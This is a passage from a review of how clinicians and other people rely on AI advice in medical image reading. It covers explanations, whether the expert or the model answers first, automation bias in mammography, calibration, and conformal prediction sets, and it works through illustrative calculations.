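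GPT-4V had to justify every label, including the wrong ones. Readers could therefore use its text to catch a mistake only if the justifications for wrong labels looked weaker than those for right ones, and lay people could not see the difference.

The experiments also differ in the source of the wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues built a bias into their model, so it could be wrong about patients whom clinicians would have diagnosed easily. Xu and colleagues used their classifiers' natural errors, which often fall on images that people would get wrong anyway. This difference may help explain why hospital clinicians lost about 11 points while primary care physicians lost almost nothing. Neither figure therefore predicts the harm in a particular clinic, which depends on the kinds of errors its own model makes.

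### An experiment to separate persuasion from usefulness

A better experiment would measure how often readers switch to the model's answer when it contradicts their own, separately for right and wrong advice. The invented figures below show how a purely persuasive explanation would differ from a useful one.

| | Switch to right advice | Switch to wrong advice | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
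| No explanation | 50% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Persuasive explanation | 70% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Useful explanation | 70% | 20% | 9.3 |

The ratio divides the odds of switching to right advice by the odds of switching to wrong advice. An explanation that only persuades multiplies both odds by the same amount and leaves the ratio at 2.3, while a useful one raises it. Both kinds can raise trust ratings, so those ratings would not show which kind an explanation is. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting than plain predictions did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) later reported better accuracy too. This is stronger evidence of a benefit, but persuading experts to follow a good model can also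 raise accuracy.

The experiment would keep the model's prediction the same and vary only the explanation shown with it. One version would have no explanation, another would have the real one, and a third would have one written for a different image with the same predicted label, matched for length and tone. If readers responded the same way to the real explanation and the one from a different image, the real explanation's content would not be helping them. A fourth version could give the best reasons for both the model's diagnosis and the closest alternative, to test whether opposing evidence makes errors easier to catch.

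*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a small test of the swap. The researchers showed clinicians a model's insulin doses for ten cases, along with reasons that had been randomly shuffled. Experts had first checked that none of the shuffled reasons made clinical sense. The clinicians were not told that the reasons were faulty.

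A study should use images that readers diagnose correctly perhaps 60% to 80% of the time unaided, so that their accuracy can rise or fall. Readers should write down their diagnoses so that researchers can see when someone switches from one wrong answer to another. Trainees and specialists should read the same images. The wrong advice should include both the model's natural errors and a planted bias, and researchers should report the results for each separately.

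The experiment would also need far more wrong advice than earlier ones included. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% in how often readers switch to wrong advice, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 290 wrong suggestions per version, all contradicting the reader's first answer. If each reader saw five of these, each version would need 58 readers, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be alike. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, about 38 physicians saw each display, and each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. Showing every reader all four versions, on different images, would reduce the number of specialists needed.

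## Should the expert see the model's answer, and when?

Explaining a model's answers has not reliably helped experts catch its mistakes, so some designers change whether or when the expert sees the answer. Evaluative AI hides the answer and shows only evidence. A human-first design shows the answer only after the expert has recorded a judgement, while an AI-first design shows it from the start.

None of the four direct tests of hiding the model's answer used medical images, and only one recruited experts. The tests of when to show it are closer to the work of image readers, because in two of them radiologists read scans.

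### House prices and incomes

The best result for evaluative AI comes from Le and colleagues' *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), in which 302 lay people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw evidence for and against each price range but no prediction.

When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction gave the same wrong answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for those who saw only evidence. But hiding the prediction also reduced agreement with the model when it was right, from 82.2% to 75.6%.

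The researchers had picked houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favours hiding the prediction. If people responded the same way to a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, hiding its prediction would lose more right answers than it saved, even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then chose correctly.

The evidence could also mislead people who were not shown a prediction. In a follow-up, the researchers asked new participants to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was favourable and every participant chose it, but the correct answer was "high".

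*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* found no benefit. Its 375 lay participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and the model scored 0.178.

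| Display | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance, especially because each person made only four estimates. But people given evidence on request had the worst average score and took significantly longer than people with no aid.

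They also seem to have used the evidence superficially. Of the 91 people in this group, 57 opened the evidence for both sides in every round, usually one within a few seconds of the other. When asked how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the person, compared with 3.1 among people with no aid. They may have relied on the model's evidence instead of examining the facts themselves, which would be over-reliance even though the model made no recommendation. Or they may have examined the facts but mentioned the evidence instead when explaining their decisions.

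### Trauma clinicians under time pressure

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the one test with experts. Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems watched videos about 12 simulated patients, based on real injured children, and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to answer. They had no scans to interpret.

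For some patients, a display summarized the findings as they came in. For others, it also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation once the report ended. The researchers simulated the aid and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

With the summary and recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no aid (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The two kinds of aid did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that adding a recommendation helps.

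The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. In the recommendation condition, clinicians were right in 64% of the answers they settled on before the recommendation appeared, compared with 55% at the same stage with the summary alone. Up to that point, both displays had given the same kind of information, so the recommendation can't have caused most of that gap. After a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 306 decisions. The summary also wasn't quite evaluative AI, because it organized facts about the patient without giving the case for and against each treatment.

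### Sensitivity and criterion

All these studies judged the aids mainly by how often people were right, which can miss a change in the kind of mistakes they make. Signal detection theory separates how often readers are right from the kind of mistakes they make. It assumes that each image gives the reader an impression of how abnormal it looks. These impressions form one bell curve for healthy images and another, further to the right, for diseased images. The reader reports disease whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off.

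The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (here also called sensitivity, though it differs from the share of disease detected). The position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is the criterion, c. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of diseased images reported as diseased) and the false-alarm rate F:

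- d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(90%) is 1.28. A negative c means the reader reports disease on weak evidence, and a positive c means the reader needs strong evidence to report it. Two invented readers each see 100 diseased and 100 healthy images.

| | Eager reader | Cautious reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
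| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

Both readers make 50 mistakes and are equally good at telling diseased images from healthy ones, but the eager reader misses 10 diseased patients and the cautious one misses 40. In a screening programme with 1,000 patients, 10 of them diseased, the eager reader would miss one and raise 396 false alarms, while the cautious reader would miss four and raise 99. An aid that made one reader behave like the other would therefore greatly change the number of missed cases and false alarms in the clinic, even though it would not change accuracy in the experiment.

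Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a shift. (This is Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI.) They gave 290 lay people in Britain puzzles made of 16 words, and asked whether a particular theme linked some of the words. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. They worked with one of five designs:

- no AI
- a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty
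- a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations
- tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation

The recommendations came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the designs, but the criterion did. Compared with having no AI, it was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation added, and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools added. It was 0.09 lower for people who saw evidence without a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation.

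Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and argue that evidence without a recommendation preserves people's own standards. The results support the first claim better than the second. The estimates for a plain recommendation (−0.19) and for evidence alone (−0.09) are close, and each has a standard error of 0.06, so the two designs may not differ in their effect. A lower criterion is also not always worse. The baseline of 1.16 was very cautious, so the recommendations may have corrected some excess caution.

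They also conclude that expertise doesn't protect people from being influenced by a recommendation, because people who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but the same criterion. But that result only shows where knowledgeable people set their criterion on average. To show that they are as easy to influence as beginners, researchers would have to compare how far a recommendation shifts each group's criterion. For radiologists, the study's method is its most useful part.

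### Judging first

Delaying the model's answer is less drastic than hiding it. Delay is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs on lay people, including asking for a decision first, showing the recommendation only on request, and making people wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but people liked them less, and they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

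*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested when to show experts the model's output. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the model's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording their own findings, which they could then revise. The middle two rows of the table are limited to findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the answers treated as correct are more reliable for those findings.

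| | AI-first | Human-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all findings (model alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which readers found the model useful | 36% | 17% |

Seeing the output first made radiologists more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. The effect was smaller for findings that needed urgent care, where it would have mattered most. When the model flagged an urgent finding, 67% of the AI-first answers agreed with it, compared with 65% of the human-first answers. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

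The human-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the model's. Readers in this group had to reopen a case they considered finished, and they rated the model lower on speed and confidence.

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reluctance among eight radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsies had confirmed the correct answers. In the first experiment, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, saw the model's answer and the areas it had marked, and then made a final decision on each. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, still below the model's 69.3%.

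Radiologists switched to the model's answer too rarely. On average, a radiologist initially disagreed with the model on 22.6 of the 75 patients. They switched to its answer on 4.6 of those patients and were right 78% of the time. On the other 18, they kept their own answer and were right only 44% of the time.

At least a month later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, including 50 from the first experiment. They began with a page showing their own accuracy before and after seeing the model's answers, along with the model's accuracy. They saw the model's answer from the start of each case. They agreed with it somewhat more often, but on the 50 repeated scans their accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% in the first experiment and 70.0% for the model. Chen and colleagues changed the order and added feedback at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.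 One summary page is also much less informative than learning the biopsy result after each patient.

### AI-first and human-first consultation in words

A language model can discuss a disagreement, which might make a second opinion harder to ignore. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. The cases were written descriptions without images. In the AI-first group, physicians saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the human-first group, they answered using ordinary references and then pasted their answers into the conversation. The software was designed to show the two opinions side by side and criticize both.

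Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 82% after consulting the model, up from 75% before. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. The model alone scored about as well as either group, so the trial found no gain from adding a physician to the model.

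These physicians revised their answers more readily than the radiologists did. In cases where the physician answered first, consulting the model raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps 52 times and lowered it 12 times. A physician can improve a written answer a little at a time, for example by adding a test, whereas a radiologist choosing between "cancer" and "no cancer" has to reverse the decision to change it.

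The physicians also influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases but only 3% of AI-first cases, even though it had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer. A vision-language model could be influenced in the same way if a reader typed an opinion into the same conversation, although a classifier that takes in only an image could not. The two opinions can be independent only if the software withholds the reader's judgement from the model until the model has answered.

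### What an independent first reading is worth

Average accuracy gives little reason to prefer having experts judge an image before or after they see the model's answer. Xu and colleagues also found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders in their skin-disease experiments. The case for judging first depends on what a hospital does with the first reading.

Independent readings are most useful when combined. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final decisions was right on 55 of 75 patients, compared with 52 for the model. In the AI-first experiment, the vote was right on 75 of 100 and the model on 76. A possible explanation is that seeing the model's answer first made the radiologists' mistakes more alike. The veterinary radiologists also agreed with one another more in the AI-first group. But the vote led by only three patients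 in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, and their two experiments used partly different scans.

It is uncertain whether experts take longer when they judge an image before seeing the model's answer. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. In Everett and colleagues' trial, human-first cases took 57 seconds longer, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Even a few extra seconds per image would add up in a screening programme.

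Entrenchment is a more serious problem, since Chen and colleagues' radiologists mostly kept their first answers even where those were usually wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that overconfidence can distort people's initial judgement and then make them give it too much weight when they receive advice. However, yes-or-no answers understate how much people change their minds, because a radiologist who goes from 90% sure to 60% sure still gives the same answer. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants moved on average about halfway from their own assessment towards the AI's, whether or not the AI's was better. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

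Human-first therefore makes most sense when disagreements go to a second reader, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, or when a hospital uses unaided readings to check whether its model still works. If one radiologist reads the image, looks at the model's output and then makes the final decision, they mostly keep their first reading, and much of the model's help is lost. AI-first preserves some of that help but offers less protection from a model that has started to fail.

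### A trial with image experts

A decisive trial would have specialists read images without aid, with the model's answer shown from the start, with the model's answer shown only after they give their own, and with evidence for and against each diagnosis but no answer. All the aided versions should use the same current model, and the correct diagnoses should come from biopsies or long follow-up. In every version, a randomly chosen half of the readers should learn the correct diagnosis after each case.

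Readers should give a probability as well as a decision. In the human-first version, they should give both before and after seeing the model's output, so that the researchers can see partial changes of mind. The researchers should report d′, c and reading time for every version, and how often different readers make the same mistake. Some of the model's errors should fall on images that specialists normally get right, so that the researchers can see whether wrong output lowers the specialists' accuracy.

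A study needs fewer readers to detect a shift in the criterion (c) than a change in sensitivity (d′). Suppose specialists detect 80% of disease with 10% false alarms, and each reads 50 diseased and 50 healthy images in each version. If the effect of an aid varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the study would need about 20 readers for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 in c between two versions, and about 50 for an equal change in d′. With four versions, each reader would have to read 400 images, which would take about 20 hours at the veterinary radiologists' pace.

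Half of the images in such a trial would show disease, far more than in screening, and readers may use a different threshold for calling an image abnormal when disease is rare. The versions that did best would therefore need a second test in a working clinic, with its usual mix of patients and time pressure.

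## How far to trust a single prediction

Experts who see a model's answer must decide how much weight to give it for the image in front of them. Some answers will be wrong, and researchers have run several experiments to study how experts respond to those errors.

### What wrong advice does to readers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from a simulated system that they believed was AI. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal breast to probable cancer and guides what happens to the patient next. The system's suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

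| Experience | Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of these drops may come from right suggestions raising the radiologists' scores, rather than wrong ones lowering them. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated these images unaided. A rating one category too high also counts as an error, though it matters much less than a missed cancer.

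In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. For example, it gave readers many chances to become suspicious, so they might follow the rare errors of a better system even more readily.

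In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers with commercial software and its real errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again six weeks later with the software's marks. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the marks. But on the 14 healthy mammograms where it had raised a false alarm, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

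The improvement on false alarms is surprising. One explanation is that the software gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which the software's marks scored 35% or less. The number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six of ten when unaided to two of ten with the software.

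A missing mark may be more dangerous than a wrong one because it gives the reader nothing to inspect. In an earlier eye-tracking study, covered in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support looked longer at the flagged areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the flags are right, but it makes an unflagged cancer easier to overlook. Taib and colleagues' results need some caution because the aided reading always came second and the test deliberately included a high share of cancers the software had missed (14 of 40).

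Experience seems to protect readers better against false findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when it marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases, though each of these figures is based on only 30 readings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast cases, each with an AI risk estimate. When the estimate was wrong, junior trainees chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases instead of 77.3%, while senior trainees barely changed (89.3% instead of 90.7%).

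How far to trust a prediction also depends on the type of finding. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms caused by large harmless calcifications, 46% of those caused by tiny ones, and only 21% of those caused by harmless masses.

Experiments that plant many errors exaggerate how much an aid changes readings overall. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainees review their own ratings of ordinary diagnostic mammograms alongside a real AI product's output. The trainees changed 9.7% of 2,230 ratings. Of the breasts that two experts judged suspicious, the trainees rated 72.0% as suspicious before the review and 82.3% after it. The study had no group that took a second look without the AI,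 so we cannot tell how much of this change came from the AI.

### Advice that comes with citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested written advice on 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 text questions alone and then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model well behind today's best. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers.

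The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

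Chanda and colleagues call the drop from 92% to 35% a safety risk, but apparent support from a citation was also a useful clue that CORA was right. CORA was right in 84% of these disagreements when a citation seemed to support it (121 of 144) and in 67% when none did (50 of 75). A physician who always switched to CORA's answer when a citation seemed to support it would have gained 121 right answers and lost 23. The 15 decisions that physicians changed from right to wrong in those cases therefore followed a policy that was sensible on average.

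The study can't show that the citations caused the switching. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

### What a disagreement should tell an expert

Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, only the model is right in 18 (0.9 × 20), and only the expert is right in 8 (0.8 × 10). They disagree in those 26 cases, and the model is right in 69% of them. An expert who always deferred to the model would be right more often overall but would abandon a right answer in nearly a third of disagreements.

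Comparing odds is a quicker way to get the same figure. The model's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the expert's are 4 to 1, so when they disagree, the odds favour the model by 9 to 4. The expert can also use odds for the kind of case at hand. An expert who is right 95% of the time when feeling this sure has odds of 19 to 1, so the model is right in only 32% of such disagreements. This adjustment works only for experts who know how often they are right when they feel sure.

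An expert and an AI are unlikely to make independent errors when they look at the same image. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), physicians were much less accurate on skin images that AI models had misclassified, and they agreed with one another less. They identified none of the basal cell carcinomas among those images. The next table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 90% but increases the overlap in errors.

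| Cases per 100 where both are wrong | Disagreements | Model right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 69% | 97% |
| 6 | 18 | 78% | 93% |
| 10 (expert shares all the model's errors) | 10 | 100% | 89% |

As the overlap between the expert's information and the model's grows, the expert has more reason to defer to the model when they disagree and less reason to feel reassured when they agree. Radiologists in the Stanford chest X-ray experiment seemed to ignore this overlap when they weighed the model's predictions.

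Rare diseases change the calculation more. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the expert's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and the model's are both 90%.

| | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the model flags disease | 1.8 | 79.2 | 2% |
| Only the expert flags disease | 0.8 | 178.2 | 99.6% |

The model is still right in 69% of all disagreements, but that average doesn't apply to either row. An expert who relied on it when the model raised an alarm would act on 81 alarms to find about two patients with cancer. Screening readers raise far fewer false alarms than this invented expert because they know the disease is rare, but it still matters whether the reader or the model raised the alarm. Even a 2% chance of cancer may justify a second look.

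An unfamiliar scanner can make the expert more likely than the model to be right when they disagree. If the model's accuracy drops to 70% on that scanner's images, the model is right in only 37% of disagreements, and the expert should usually keep their own answer. The expert can't see that drop in a single image, but a department could notice it because disagreements would rise from 26 to 38 per 100 cases.

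### Calibrated probabilities

All these figures use the model's average accuracy. A calibrated probability instead gives the chance that the model is right about the image at hand. If that probability is 99% and the expert is right 80% of the time on such images, the model is right in 96% of disagreements. If the probability is 60%, the model is right in 27% of disagreements. In practice, the expert's accuracy would probably also be lower on images that are hard for the model.

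Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. A common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number before converting the scores to probabilities, which leaves the ranking of the images unchanged. Dividing the raw scores by 2, for example, would lower a probability of 0.88 to 0.73. Developers choose the divisor that makes the probabilities fit a separate set of cases with known diagnoses.

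Checking calibration takes many cases. If 80 of 100 images with outputs near 0.8 turn out to show disease, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The check also applies only to the hospital and patients that supplied the images.

Showing readers the system's confidence may not be a sufficient safeguard. Dratsch suggested it, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw an uncertainty score beside each prediction about a blood cell and still agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which were misleading.

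### Unfamiliar images and abstention

When a model gives a low probability, the uncertainty may come from the patient or the data, as with a blurred X-ray, or from the model's own limits. *Before the Clinic* (2025) distinguishes the two. A blurred X-ray calls for another image or test. If the model has never learned about the patient's condition, it should give no prediction.

An aid's prediction can be wrong even when it reports high confidence, especially for an image unlike any in training, so some aids run a separate check. One such check compares the new image's embedding with those of the training images and warns the reader if even the nearest ones are unusually far away. Developers can set the distance limit so that about 1% of ordinary images trigger a false warning. The check can also miss a change in the image that barely moves the embedding but still changes the prediction.

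*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* shows why such a check might help. In that workflow, no ophthalmologist reviews images the AI passes as normal. Several missed cases of macular degeneration had atypical features, including damage from severe short-sightedness. Lowering the alarm threshold sent many more images to ophthalmologists but recovered little of the lost sensitivity for that disease. The paper suggests testing referral based on uncertainty instead.

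Abstention means the model withholds its answer when its confidence is too low. The remaining answers are usually more accurate, and developers can estimate their accuracy from past cases. But *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that this estimate becomes less certain as the model rejects more cases, because fewer answers remain to estimate accuracy from.

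Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a mammography aid presented in December 2026 that sorts predictions into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and uncertain cases in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this aid (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided. Specificity and the area under the curve did not change significantly.

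The negative predictive value, the share of negative readings that were correct, rose from 66.4% unaided to 94.6%. The low unaided figure suggests that roughly half of the test cases were cancers. In a screening population with 1% prevalence, even readers who miss 38% of cancers have a negative predictive value above 99%, so the gain there would be less than one percentage point. Hall's article doesn't give the number of readers or cases, and Manisha Bahl, who presented the work, called for larger reader studies. The result is promising but doesn't yet show that the zones reduce automation bias in a clinic.

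*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from aids that settle the clearest positive and negative mammograms and leave the rest to radiologists. In its model, radiologists could gain from such an aid even when the AI was no better than they were. When the AI was much better, they could gain a lot even if the combination never beat the AI alone.

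### Prediction sets

A prediction set avoids choosing one label when several are plausible. The standard way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any classifier's probabilities. Paat and Shen describe the basic procedure. With 99 past cases, and sets that may miss the true label 10% of the time, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 images with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
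2. For each, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high score means the model did badly on that image.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. Its position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that it is 0.75.
4. For a new image, compute the same score for every possible label and keep the labels that score 0.75 or less. These are the labels with a probability of at least 0.25.

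If the model gives a new lesion 0.55 for melanoma, 0.30 for a mole and 0.15 for a keratosis, the set contains melanoma and mole. If it gives 0.97 for a mole, the set contains only mole. If it spreads its probability over five labels and none reaches the 0.25 cutoff, the set is empty.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be larger. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) calls the formal condition exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. A new scanner or a different patient population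 can break this condition.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over patients and isn't guaranteed for each one. If the sets contain the true label for 95% of 900 easy images and 45% of 100 hard ones, the total is still 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) found this problem in CT images of organs. A popular version of the method met its overall target but fell below it on ambiguous images, and it offered more than one label for only 10 of 17,778 images.

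The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past cases. With 99 cases, the true rate can easily fall to 84% or rise to 95%, depending on which cases are used. With 999 cases, it will usually be between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore argues that the guarantee is useful only when there are enough past cases.

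Clinicians may easily misread a set with one label as 90% certain. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get one label and 400 get several, and the larger sets contain the correct label 99% of the time. The single labels then need to be right only 84% of the time for 90% of all sets to contain the correct label. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* warns that the method guarantees nothing about single-label sets in particular.

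The average accuracy of prediction sets is least informative for rare diseases. If 2% of lesions are melanomas, sets that never include melanoma could still contain the correct diagnosis for 98% of lesions. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models an expert who always picks the true label if the set contains it. Even this expert would diagnose a disease correctly only as often as the sets include it when it is present. Developers can compute a separate cut-off for each disease, but this requires enough past cases of each one.

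Verifying a strict limit on dangerous errors takes even more cases. To show with 95% confidence that an aid makes a severe error in fewer than 1% of serious cases, a hospital would need about 300 serious cases without any such error. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested this kind of claim in three imaging settings. It could certify a 5% limit in two of them but could not certify a 1% limit in any, because there were too few serious cases.

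A set of predictions can still include the right diagnosis when the model's top answer is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer models, this happened for 79.7% of the samples the top answer got wrong. One patient's set left open whether the tumour had a low level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, so the pathologist would know to order a further test.

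### Prediction sets in the hands of people

Two large experiments, neither with medical readers, gave different results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 600 paid participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with no help or with a list of fixed length, though not consistently faster. The sets made people less accurate on groups in the data where the model did badly. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) also tested 600 people, who did worse with conformal sets than with a short list of the model's top guesses on images like the training data, but better on unfamiliar images.

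The two studies made different comparisons. In the first, both kinds of list had the same chance of containing the true label, so the study isolated the benefit of letting the length vary. In the second, the sets could become very long on hard images. Together, the studies suggest that sets help most when their length is informative and they stay short enough to use.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a guarantee about average coverage may not match what a decision maker needs. A dermatologist deciding whether to biopsy needs the probability of melanoma, but the prediction set "melanoma, mole" can appear whether that probability is 30% or 70%. Some researchers would require experts to choose from the set, as Paat and Shen do in their simulations. With 90% coverage, no expert could then be right more than 90% of the time.

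Even a well-built prediction set may not match what experts find ambiguous. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets exactly matched the labels experts had given an image only about a third of the time.

### What leading models still get wrong in images

Most of these experiments used older or simulated models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain often come from misreading images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. They kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%).

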